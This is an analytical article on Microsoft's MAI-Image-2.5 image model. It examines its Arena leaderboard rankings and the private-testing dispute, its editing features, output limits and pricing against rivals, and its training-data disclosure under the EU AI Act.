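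The May result ranked single models, while the third place that Microsoft announced in March counted each developer's models as one family. By late May, MAI-Image-2 had dropped to ninth place among single models. Counted by developer, Microsoft would have been fifth without the new model, because xAI had reached a score of 1228 and Luma AI 1192. MAI-Image-2.5 put Microsoft back in third place by developer and, for the first time, in third place among single models. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, treated the March and May results as the same kind and wrote that MAI-Image-2.5 strengthened Microsoft's position in the top three, though Microsoft would not have been in the top three by either count without it.

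Microsoft was nevertheless further from the top than before. MAI-Image-2's launch score was 58 points below OpenAI's best score of February, while MAI-Image-2.5 started 134 points below GPT-Image-2. The rank that a given score earns also falls quickly as new models arrive. Six months later, a new model entered the ranking in eleventh place with 1296 points, 42 more than MAI-Image-2.5 had in May, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

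### Why GPT-Image-2 fell from 1512 to 1388

By the time of Microsoft's announcement, GPT-Image-2's score had fallen to 1388 points from the 1512 that Arena (2026) reported in April. Nano Banana 2's score had barely changed, from 1270 to 1271, so the scale as a whole hadn't shifted. GPT-Image-2's expected share of wins against Nano Banana 2 had dropped from 80% to 66%.

Arena's leaderboard changelog helps explain the fall in GPT-Image-2's score. On 5 May, Arena updated the score and wrote that the new one "reflects performance across Arena's full user base", adding that scores settle as more of the public uses a model. The April score must therefore have come from only part of Arena's users. Arena doesn't say which part, or why those users liked the model so much more than everyone else did. It published the April score on the day OpenAI introduced the model, so most of the votes were probably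 cast before the launch. The changelog doesn't give the updated score, so some of the fall may have come after 5 May.

Random variation in the votes can't explain a drop this large, since the interval is only about ±22 points even at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes. The drop must come from who voted, which the interval doesn't measure.

The correction made Microsoft's position look much better. Against a leader scoring 1512, MAI-Image-2.5 would have been 258 points behind and expected to lose more than 81% of their pairings. But Microsoft's score was new too, and most or all of its 5,264 votes must also have been cast before the announcement. On 26 May, nobody outside Arena could tell whether Microsoft's score would fall in the same way.

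### The dispute over private testing

Arena accepts several code-named versions of an unreleased model, so a developer can see how each one scores before deciding which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that this practice distorted Arena's ranking of chat models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

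Their audit covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew such tests were possible.

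Testing many versions can raise a developer's best score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score is partly luck, so a developer who keeps the highest of ten scores is choosing the luckiest one. With intervals of ±8 points, the standard error (the typical size of the luck) is about 4 points. The highest score among ten equally good versions will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 6 points too high.

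Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. In a second test they submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The researchers also simulated the effect of more tests, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The first gain requires a standard deviation between versions of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

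Arena first replied on social media that it published scores only for models that developers released. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing because the reply didn't address the paper's argument. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't help if the developer has already used the other scores to choose that model.

In its full answer, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same objection and puts the effect at a tenth of what the researchers had claimed.

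LMArena is right about the size of the gain from luck. The arithmetic above gives about 15 points for 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each, close to LMArena's figure of 11. The paper's inconsistent figures also show how much the simulated gain depends on the assumed spread. LMArena answered that the 17-point difference between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B was ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the researchers, who submitted identical copies to show that a developer could keep the luckier score.

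The larger disagreement is about versions that differ. LMArena thinks it is good if Arena helps developers find their best model, because the public then gets that model. But the version Arena's voters like best isn't necessarily the best for other people. Singh and colleagues also found that developers can learn what Arena's voters want. They trained three copies of a model on different amounts of Arena data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained with the most won 49.9%. The same training slightly lowered the score on a general knowledge test, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge had decided the comparisons with Llama, so they don't establish what would happen with human voters.

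The two sides also disagreed about whether developers were treated unequally. LMArena said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had recommended setting a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Arena adopted neither recommendation. In its reply, it offered to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The "preliminary" tag it introduced in September 2025 goes further because it applies no matter how many models the developer tested. But under its April 2026 policy, Arena still sends private test results only to the developer.

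### Private testing of image models

Singh and colleagues studied chat models and models that interpret images, but not image generators, so their figures don't apply to MAI-Image-2.5. Selection is possible with image generators too, because Arena's policy on unreleased models makes no exception for them. Unreleased image models do appear on the site, including one called "mona-lisa-1" that users noticed in August 2026. According to ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026), some of its pictures carried a hidden watermark associated with OpenAI, and people guessed that it was the next GPT-Image model.

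The complaint about unequal data also has a parallel in the image rankings. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's chat battles. Based on vote totals in the late-May image table, Google's models made about 31% of all appearances, OpenAI's about 10% and Microsoft's less than 2%. Some of this gap reflects how many models each company has and how long they have been listed. Still, Google had far more votes and prompts from Arena than Microsoft did, which would be an advantage if such data helps developers improve their image models.

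Microsoft did not disclose in either the May post or the June card how many versions of MAI-Image-2.5 it tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies that face the same test questions tend to make the same mistakes and offer fewer chances for a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions count as 5 to 19 independent ones.

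A simplified form of this calculation, which assumes that each version's luck is independent, can be applied to Microsoft's 9-point lead over fourth place. The lead is about 1.97 times its standard error. To meet the usual standard of a 5% risk of a false claim, that ratio must reach 1.64 for a model tested alone, 1.95 for the better of two versions and 2.12 for the best of three. Third place would therefore still be statistically secure, though barely, if Microsoft had tested two versions, but not if it had tested three. Such fragile leads are common on leaderboards. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks language models, and found that in 391 the lead was too small to be convincing even without any hidden versions.

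New votes are the best test of whether luck or an unusual group of early voters had inflated the May score. Whatever Microsoft tested before May, MAI-Image-2.5's score didn't fall as GPT-Image-2's did. When Microsoft launched MAI-Image-2.6 in August, it announced a 79-point gain over MAI-Image-2.5, and DoNews' *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6文生图模型，Arena排名升至第二* (2026) gives the new model's score as 1336. That puts MAI-Image-2.5 at 1257, three points above its May score. Its text-rendering score also held up, at 1284 in August against 1278 in the June card, according to 钟's *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (2026).

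### A second set of voters

A separate leaderboard can help show whether a model suits Arena's users better than other people, which new votes on Arena can't. One such leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, had collected 15,019 samples for MAI-Image-2.5 by 29 September 2026. The table shows Artificial Analysis and Arena scores for models that were already out in May. The scales differ, so only the order and relative gaps within each column are comparable.

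| Model | Arena, late May | Artificial Analysis, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 1388 ± 6 | 1171 ± 9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1271 ± 5 | 1124 ± 8 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1254 ± 8 | 1103 ± 8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1245 ± 4 | 1100 ± 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1241 ± 4 | 1105 ± 9 |
| MAI-Image-2 | 1182 ± 5 | 1009 ± 9 |

Artificial Analysis scores GPT-Image-1.5 two points above MAI-Image-2.5, which puts Microsoft's model fourth among those available in May. The intervals are eight or nine points, so the two models are tied for third with Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana 2 is clearly ahead on both sites. This agreement between the sites makes it unlikely that MAI-Image-2.5's place on Arena depended on unusual preferences among Arena's voters.

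The sites' results differ more for GPT-Image-2, the top model. On Arena, it led MAI-Image-2.5 by 134 points, nearly twice the 72 points Microsoft had gained since MAI-Image-2 in March. On Artificial Analysis, it led by 68 points, less than Microsoft's gain of 94, although that site tested GPT-Image-2 at its high quality setting and Arena tested it at medium.

The comparison is limited because the September scores came four months after Arena's, and the order on Artificial Analysis changed a good deal over the summer. On 21 June, when MAI-Image-2.5 wasn't in the top five there, GPT-Image-1.5 led Nano Banana 2 by 10 points. By September, Nano Banana 2 was ahead by 19. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, released in June, was level with GPT-Image-1.5 at first but 85 points behind it by September.

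## The release of 2 June 2026: editing, design and price

Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.5 during its developer conference, Build, on 2 June 2026, a week after announcing the model. The main addition was editing, which text-to-image rankings don't measure. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven new in-house models that day. Microsoft also released MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, a faster and cheaper version.

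### Where people could use it

Developers could use both versions through Microsoft Foundry, and anyone could try them on MAI Playground. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, also offered MAI-Image-2.5. OpenRouter's chief executive said 9 million developers used the service.

Microsoft advertised "production-ready image workflows", but the first terms in Foundry didn't allow production use. The model card describes access there as a private preview that would expand to a public one. The private-preview terms let customers use the model only inside their own company and let Microsoft change or withdraw it without notice, according to Ganguly's *Build a Production Editing Recipe with MAI-Image-2.5*, a notebook of sample code for the launch.

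The request limits are also low. According to Microsoft's developer guide, paying customers can send between 2 and 12 requests a minute to MAI-Image-2.5, depending on their tier. The limits for April's MAI-Image-2-Efficient run from 18 to 180. At the top tier, a shop would need almost three days to process 50,000 product photos with MAI-Image-2.5, and under five hours with the April model. Flash has the same limits as the full model, although Microsoft recommends it for "fast, scalable production workloads". Customers can apply for higher limits.

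Microsoft immediately put the model into PowerPoint and OneDrive, its file storage service. PowerPoint users could generate pictures and slides from a prompt, while OneDrive was gradually adding photo editing to remove distractions, clean up backgrounds and enhance pictures.

Bing and Copilot had both begun to receive MAI-Image-2 in March, but Microsoft mentions neither in the launch post or the model card for MAI-Image-2.5. Bing had it by July, when Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* named MAI-Image-2.5 as the default model in Bing Image Creator. (Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Announces New Model Variants, Minor Shift Away from OpenAI* names the more expensive Pro version instead, but Microsoft AI's own post is the better authority.)

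Microsoft AI didn't announce the model for the Copilot assistant in either post. The July post lists Bing, PowerPoint, OneDrive, Dynamics 365 and Azure among the products that use Microsoft AI's models. The only Copilot it mentions is Dragon Copilot, a medical product that uses a transcription model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for businesses, had received OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 the previous winter. A Microsoft notice (2025) scheduled the rollout from late December to late January.

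### Size and output limits

MAI-Image-2.5 has 20 billion non-embedding parameters, according to the model card. Microsoft had given only a range of 10 to 50 billion for MAI-Image-2. At two bytes per parameter, the new model's weights take up 40 gigabytes. That is half the memory of a standard Nvidia H100 chip, so one chip can hold the weights and still have memory left to run the model.

Microsoft says it rebuilt the model "from the ground up" for editing. Training had begun 46 days before the release and was still going on. The model card lists "N/A" under "model dependencies", which is consistent with building it from scratch, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the team reused any part of MAI-Image-2.

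The model accepts text and, for editing, a picture. The context length, which limits the length of a prompt, is 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. That is far more than a description of a picture needs, though it could help someone who wants a slide based on a long document. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue page, *MAI-Image-2.5*, gives 131,072 tokens instead. The lower figure is safer to plan with because the model card and the developer guide both give it.

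An output image can have at most 1,048,576 pixels, the number in a square of 1024 by 1024. MAI-Image-2 had the same limit for a square, but neither side could be longer than 1024. With MAI-Image-2.5 one side can be longer if the other is shorter. For a widescreen slide with proportions of 16 to 9, let the width be 16k and the height 9k:

16k × 9k = 144k² ≤ 1,048,576

The largest possible k is 85.33, which makes the slide 1365 pixels wide and 768 high. That is 1,048,320 pixels, 256 below the limit, so another column of 768 pixels wouldn't fit.

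This is also the widest picture the model can make in Foundry, because the developer guide requires each side to be at least 768 pixels. To make a 21:9 website banner, a user has to crop the slide to 1365 by 585 pixels. To fill a full-HD screen, which is 1920 pixels wide, software has to stretch the uncropped slide by 41% in each direction, which adds no detail. Google's Nano Banana 2 could already produce pictures at 4K.

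The limit matters even more for editing. A 12-megapixel phone photo measures 4000 by 3000 pixels, but the model can return a picture of that shape no larger than 1182 by 886, which is less than 9% of the original pixels. Even the parts that look unchanged lose most of their fine detail. An app can avoid this by pasting only the edited area back into the original photo, but Microsoft doesn't say whether OneDrive does so.

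### What makes editing hard

Microsoft claims three main editing abilities: changing one part of a picture without disturbing the rest, filling in areas convincingly, and keeping people recognizable. *MAI-Image-2.5*, a page on Microsoft's Azure AI Labs site, describes the aim as "control with preservation", though these two goals tend to conflict.

When a diffusion model edits a picture, it normally redraws all of it, including the parts that should stay the same. A common solution is to give the network the original as an input at every step, so that it can copy those parts. Suppose a user wants to change "SALE" to "SOLD" on a sign that covers 2% of a photo. The other 98%, about a million pixels, should stay the same. If every pixel came out brighter by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, the squared error would be only 0.0004 per pixel. Training would barely penalize this, but someone switching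 between the two versions could see the whole photo change. A model can also copy too much. Returning the photo untouched would get 98% of the pixels right but leave the sign unedited.

Inpainting means filling in part of a picture so that it fits its surroundings. In many programs the user marks the area with a mask, a map of the pixels that may change. The software can protect everything outside the mask by overwriting those pixels at each denoising step with the original, mixed with the right amount of noise for that step. No noise remains at the end, so every protected pixel has exactly its old value. Filling the area inside the mask is harder. If a user removes a man standing in front of a fence, the photo doesn't show the fence behind him, so the model has to invent it, with the posts at the right spacing and the rails meeting the visible ones on both sides. If the man's shadow lies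 outside the mask, it is protected too and stays in the picture after he is removed.

The developer guide for MAI-Image-2.5 lists no setting for a mask, which would mark the area to edit. A developer sends one picture and a written instruction, and the model must infer from the words which pixels to change. This makes the tool easier to use and lets the model remove, for example, a man's shadow along with the man, but the request can't guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same.

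Errors can also build up, because people often edit a picture several times and each edit starts from the previous result. If each edit lost 1% of the fine detail, ten edits would lose almost 10%. In the model card, Microsoft claims "strong visual consistency" across repeated edits but gives no measurement.

Keeping a face recognizable is difficult because people notice tiny changes in faces they know, while the training loss gives a face little weight. In a group photo of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a face of 100 by 100 makes up less than 1% of the picture. A small shift in the distance between the eyes hardly affects the average error, but it can make the person look like someone else. Some edits also have to change the face. A smile moves the cheeks and narrows the eyes. In the hardest case, turning a head from profile to front, the model has to invent the half of the face that the photo doesn't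 show. Microsoft claims that MAI-Image-2.5 keeps a recognizable likeness through changes of "pose, expression or viewpoint", which includes such a turn.

People often ask for such edits. *Understanding Generative AI* (2026) analysed 82,976 real requests for photo edits and found that 53.5% concerned people, including their bodies and clothes. About one in seven requests involved more than one picture, for example to combine them, but the Foundry guide provides for only one picture per request.

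Microsoft also lists the removal of motion blur among the model's editing skills. Blur destroys information, so the model has to fill in details that look likely. That may be enough for a holiday photo, but if the model sharpens a blurred number plate, the legible digits could be wrong. Microsoft warns in the launch post that the model may produce "plausible but inaccurate" details, and advises people to check images before using them in legal, medical or identity-related work.

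### Second place in editing

Microsoft announced that MAI-Image-2.5 was second on Arena's image-editing leaderboard, ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. The line under the announcement's headline appears to say "Nano Banana 2.1", but the final 1 is a footnote mark, and the footnote gives the date of the ranking, 2 June 2026. Ubergizmo's report from Build, *Microsoft launches new AI to rival Google Nano Banana in image generation* (2026), names the model correctly. The misreading is easier to make now because Google has since released a real Nano Banana 2.1, which Arena added to its leaderboards on 6 October.

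A model could take second place in editing by being slightly better than five nearly equal models. In Arena's (2026) editing table of 22 May, an OpenAI model was first with 1467 ± 5 points. The next five models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, scored between 1387 and 1392, so close that each could have ranked anywhere from second to sixth.

Microsoft published the rank without a score. In August, Arena reported that Microsoft's next model had 1420 points for single-image editing, 19 more than MAI-Image-2.5, which therefore had 1401. If MAI-Image-2.5 had about the same score in June, it was 9 points ahead of May's second-placed model and 66 behind the leader. Voters would then be expected to prefer its edits to the former's 51.3% of the time and to the leader's 40.6% of the time. By August, MAI-Image-2.5 had slipped to fifth.

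Microsoft's descriptions of the result vary. The launch post ranks the model second for editing, while the model card of the same date places it only in the top three. They also differ on whether it surpasses or only equals GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, in both editing and text-to-image. The Azure AI Labs page gives the ranking by "model families", as Microsoft did for MAI-Image-2 in March.

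The model card's table of scores covers only text-to-image generation, so it doesn't settle the matter. For editing, Microsoft provides a chart in the launch post.

### Win rates in twelve categories

The chart shows how often MAI-Image-2.5 won, tied or lost in 12 categories of edits. Arena users voted on 31 May and 1 June, the two days before the release, comparing its edits with those of "all active models". Microsoft left out matches in which the voter rated both pictures poor, and categories with fewer than 100 judged matches. It sorted the remaining categories by net advantage, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

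These are reasonable ways to make a chart readable, but they can make an editor look more dependable than it is. Suppose that in 200 matches MAI-Image-2.5 wins 80, loses 60 and ties 20, and in the other 40 both edits are poor. Across all 200 matches, it wins 40% and has a net advantage of 10 percentage points. Without the 40 failures, it wins 50% and its advantage rises to 12.5 points. Leaving them out doesn't change which model is ahead, but it hides how often the edit was useless, which matters to someone who needs one good result.

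The distortion is largest for the most difficult edits, since both models tend to fail at them. These categories could disappear from the chart if Microsoft applied its minimum number of matches after removing those where both edits were poor. For example, a category with 200 matches would fall below the minimum if 120 were removed and only 80 remained. Microsoft doesn't say which step came first or how many categories it dropped.

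With a minimum of 100 matches, chance can also affect the results a lot. For example, 45 wins, 40 losses and 15 ties give a net advantage of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±18 points. Another two days of votes could easily change the order of the smaller categories in such a chart.

A win rate also depends on the choice of opponents. Arena's editing table of 22 May contained 47 models, with a median score of 1244. A model with 1401 points should beat the median model 71% of the time, so a model can win most of its matches without being close to the best. Separate win rates against GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 would be more useful to a customer choosing between these models.

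Microsoft doesn't explain who sorted the June matches into 12 categories, or how. The categories weren't ones Arena had published. Arena didn't give its editing rankings the same seven categories as its text-to-image ranking until 30 July.

Two simple tests could supplement the votes. Software can measure how much the pixels outside the edited area have changed, and a face-recognition program can compare a person before and after an edit. Microsoft published no results from either test for MAI-Image-2.5. Arena voters know the original picture and can reject an edit that spoils it, but they may still choose the prettier of two edits even if the other preserved the face better.

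In a July post, Microsoft AI reported that save rates had risen by 26% in OneDrive, where MAI-Image-2.5 was by then the default model for the main editing tasks. If people had previously saved 50 of every 100 edits, they would now save 63. Save rates are useful evidence because people are judging their own photos and have a reason to discard an edit that changes a relative's face. But part of the rise may be due to speed. Microsoft AI also reported that P95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, had fallen by about 25%, and people who wait less may give up less often. The post doesn't name the model that MAI-Image-2.5 replaced or give the number of users.

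Artificial Analysis ranks editing models separately, using votes from the public and from people it recruits through the research service Prolific. In the autumn, GPT-Image-2 at high quality was fifth on its *Image Editing Leaderboard* with 1122 points, and MAI-Image-2.5 was outside the top five.

### What a picture costs

MAI-Image-2.5 costs $5 per million tokens of text input, $8 per million of image input and $47 per million of image output. The output price is 42% higher than MAI-Image-2's $33. Flash costs $1.75 per million tokens for either kind of input and $19.50 for output, the same output price as April's Efficient version, which couldn't edit images.

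Prices per token aren't very informative until one knows how many tokens make a picture. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of 1,000 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels at a model's default settings, and for MAI-Image-2.5 it gives $48.10. One image therefore costs $0.0481, and the number of tokens follows:

$0.0481 ÷ ($47 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 1,023

Each image almost certainly uses exactly 1,024 output tokens, which would cost $48.13 per thousand images. Maxim AI's *mai-image-2.5 Cost Calculator* also gives 1,024 as the model's maximum output on OpenRouter. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, since the picture has 1,024 times as many pixels as tokens. The Foundry catalogue page lists a limit of 4,096 output tokens, but an image that used them all would cost 19 cents, four times what Artificial Analysis found.

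An edit costs a little more because the customer also pays for the original picture. If the original also counts as 1,024 tokens, it adds 0.8 cents, and an edit with a short instruction costs about 5.6 cents. The same edit with Flash would cost about 2.2 cents.

The table compares the costs that Artificial Analysis listed on 29 September 2026. The score is Artificial Analysis's own text-to-image score, and the number of tokens is the cost of an image divided by the price of a token.

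| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 1,000 images | Tokens per image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, high quality | $30.00 | $211.00 | about 7,030 | 1171 |
| Nano Banana 2 | not compared | $67.00 | not compared | 1124 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | $47.00 | $48.10 | about 1,020 | 1103 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | $19.50 | $20.00 | about 1,030 | 1033 |
| MAI-Image-2 | $33.00 | $35.00 | about 1,060 | 1009 |

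OpenAI charges less per token than Microsoft, but an image from its model costs more than four times as much because it uses about seven times as many tokens. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* gives the $30 rate and states that the newer model's token prices match GPT-Image-2's. Nano Banana 2 costs 39% more than MAI-Image-2.5 and scores 21 points higher.

The price comparison with OpenAI depends heavily on the quality setting. WaveSpeed's *GPT Image 2 Pricing 2026* gives $0.006, $0.053 and $0.211 as common estimates for a GPT-Image-2 picture. The last matches Artificial Analysis's figure for high quality, so the other two are presumably for low and medium. Arena tested the model at medium. At $0.053, a medium-quality picture costs about half a cent more than Microsoft's, and Arena's late-May ranking implies that voters would prefer it to Microsoft's 68% of the time.

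This weakens Microsoft's claim of "leading price-to-performance on Arena score". The launch post gives no formula for price-to-performance, so the claim might hold under some definition, but many customers would pay half a cent more for a picture that wins two comparisons out of three. Actual costs may differ from these estimates. In its November ranking for edits that combine several images, Arena (2026) lists a median of 7 cents for both GPT-Image-2 at medium quality and Nano Banana 2 with web search, but those figures may include the cost of reading several input pictures.

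Microsoft has a better case against the two models it named in the launch post. On Artificial Analysis, GPT-Image-1.5 at high quality and Nano Banana Pro are tied with MAI-Image-2.5 in score but cost $133 and $134 per 1,000 images, nearly three times as much. Of the models released by June, only GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-1.5 scored higher in September, and Artificial Analysis lists a higher cost for each.

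Flash was the clearer improvement for customers on a budget. It scores 44 points more than MAI-Image-2-Efficient, which costs $22 per 1,000 images, and 24 points more than the full MAI-Image-2 at little more than half the cost. It scores 70 points less than MAI-Image-2.5, slightly more than the 68 points between MAI-Image-2.5 and GPT-Image-2. Microsoft calls Flash faster in the launch post but doesn't say by how much.

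Microsoft's own savings may be larger than its customers'. In July, Microsoft AI reported that using MAI-Image-2.5 for image-to-image work in PowerPoint cut the cost of graphics chips by "up to 84%" compared with GPT-Image-2, but it didn't state the quality setting for OpenAI's model. At list prices, MAI-Image-2.5 is 77% cheaper than GPT-Image-2 at high quality but only about 9% cheaper than the presumed medium setting, so the PowerPoint saving could depend just as much on which setting Microsoft had been using.

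## Training data and safety testing

Microsoft published its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) with the model. The summary, last updated on 31 May, follows a template that the European Union requires. It lists the types of training data sources and some of the filters, but Wikipedia is the only source Microsoft names.

### Where the pictures came from

The template offers three size ranges for each kind of data. Microsoft ticked the highest for images, more than 1 billion. For text, it ticked the range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The text is mostly captions, and Microsoft says all of it is in English.

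| Source | What Microsoft discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Text and images from Wikipedia | Which copy of Wikipedia, and the names of smaller collections |
| Licensed collections | Images, under agreements with rights holders | The names of the rights holders |
| Other private collections | Images and machine-written captions | The names of the suppliers, because of confidentiality terms |
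| Web pages | Images and their descriptions, collected from February 2024 to May 2026 | The names of the websites |
| Microsoft's users | No data used | |

Microsoft doesn't disclose how much each source contributed, and it isn't required to. Licensed pictures could be 1% of the total or most of it. The template requires developers to name any public collection that makes up more than 3% of their public data of a given kind. If Microsoft followed this rule, each unnamed collection makes up 3% or less.

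Bingbot, the program that copies web pages for Bing, collected the web pictures and their alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who can't see them. Microsoft says the pictures came mainly from image hosts, blogs, social platforms, online shops and regional portals, with a few large social platforms and hosts supplying a disproportionate share. Microsoft then filtered the pictures for duplicates, watermarks, quality, visual appeal and safety. It gave special attention to portraits, full-body shots and pictures with complicated lighting such as shadows, which fits its claims about the model's strengths.

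Microsoft answered "no" when asked whether it had trained the model on people's prompts or on data from their use of its other products. That should rule out training on photos stored in OneDrive, where the model now edits pictures.

The summary doesn't explain how the model learned to edit. Models usually learn this from examples that each contain an original picture, an instruction and the edited result. The summary and the model card describe only pictures with captions, although Microsoft says it rebuilt the model for editing. Developers often use other AI models to make such examples. If Microsoft did so, the template required it to name any of those models that were on the market.

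### Machine-written captions and rendered signs

Alt text often describes an image poorly. A bakery owner might label a photo of the shop "our new home" and not mention the sign above the door, which reads FRESH BREAD. During training, the network then has to remove noise from the sign without being given its text. The output with the smallest average error is a blend of all the plausible letters, like the blend of snow and coat in the earlier pixel example. A caption that quotes the sign narrows the possibilities to pictures with those letters, so the network can learn to connect the spelling in a prompt with shapes in the image.

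Microsoft therefore used vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, to write new captions. Its one example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which captioned about 1,000 images. That is at most one in a million of the training images, so other models must have written nearly all the machine-made captions. Microsoft describes these models only as open-source or licensed. It wasn't required to name them, because the template doesn't count AI-written image descriptions as synthetic data.

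Microsoft also used an open-source 3D program to make pictures of objects with words on them, such as billboards. The captions can quote this text exactly because someone typed it in, whereas a captioning model may misread a photographed sign that is at an angle or in shadow. The designer can also include words that rarely appear on signs in photographs, such as "apothecary". A model is more likely to misspell words that are rare in its training data.

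Microsoft says synthetic data helped the model draw text, but it doesn't compare versions trained with and without that data. Text rendering improved more than any other category in both of Microsoft's last two model generations. But the rendered signs alone can't explain the latest gain, because Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) describes the same methods in the same words, including the 1,000 captions by GPT-4o. Microsoft may have made many more signs for the new model, or something else may have caused the improvement.

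The English-only training text may limit how well the model draws lettering in other languages. Bingbot collected pictures from Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Korean sites, so the training images presumably include those scripts. But a caption that translates a Japanese sign into English doesn't show the model which characters to draw.

### Copyright and opt-outs

Microsoft confirms that the training data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. For details it refers readers to its answer about private collections. That answer is too narrow, because a photograph normally has copyright protection from the moment someone takes it, so the pictures from blogs and social platforms must also include many protected works.

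EU law allows companies to copy such works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't opted out. A 2019 directive defines this mining as automated analysis that produces information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The EU's Court of Justice hasn't yet decided whether the definition covers training a generative model. Its first case on generative AI concerns Google's chatbot and a Hungarian publisher's news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing suggested that Google had trained on the articles. He provisionally considers that training involves copying protected works, but he appears to accept that the mining exception covers it. His opinion doesn't bind the court and deals with language models, but the same exception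 applies to pictures.

If that view prevails, the opt-out becomes the main protection for people who don't want their work used. Microsoft says it excluded content behind paywalls and passwords, and sites that had opted out through "published web controls". The main control is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Microsoft also respects certain tags inside web pages and left out sites on the US government's list of notorious markets for piracy.

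These controls suit a newspaper with its own website better than a photographer who posts on a social network, because only the network's owner can change its robots.txt. This is a serious limitation for MAI-Image-2.5 because so many of its web pictures came from large platforms. Someone else may also have copied the photographer's work to a site that hasn't opted out.

Bingbot collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks it entirely may also disappear from Bing's results. Page tags are meant to give site owners finer control, but an owner who sees Bingbot in the visitor records can't tell whether Microsoft used the pages for training.

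Microsoft says it checked the robots.txt rules in force when it accessed the data for training. A site that opted out before then should therefore have been excluded, even if Bingbot had already visited it. Opting out after training was too late for this model.

### What EU law requires and why rights holders object

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what that means. A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market, and update it at least every six months if it trains the model on enough new data to change the summary's contents. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce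 it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Microsoft would be several billion euros.

The most demanding requirement is that a large company list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Microsoft doesn't meet this requirement, because it only describes "a blend" of site types and lists country endings such as .jp and .de. The template asks for a list of names in the form "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also calls for a list, although the Commission's notice asks for the information in "summarised narrative form".

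Even a complete list wouldn't satisfy many rights holders. When the template came out, the European Federation of Journalists and other media and creative groups accused the Commission of caving in to Big Tech. They had wanted much more detail about where training data came from. The Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the template may not be enough for people who want to identify and license particular works. For example, a photographer might learn that Microsoft crawled a certain image host, but not whether it used any of her pictures.

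The Commission answers that the law requires a summary, and that listing every work would go beyond this. It also wants to protect trade secrets. For sites outside the top 10%, it recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Microsoft gives a contact address in its summary but doesn't mention answering such requests.

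Technology companies also defend the opt-out system itself. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper financed by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that requiring a licence for every item would be a major barrier to AI development. In his view, the opt-out lets creators keep control, and copyright still applies to a finished model's output. He accepts that the system works only if opt-outs are standardised, machine-readable and clearly valid. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry site, Wham (2026) also favours international standards and warns the Commission against mandating flawed opt-out methods.

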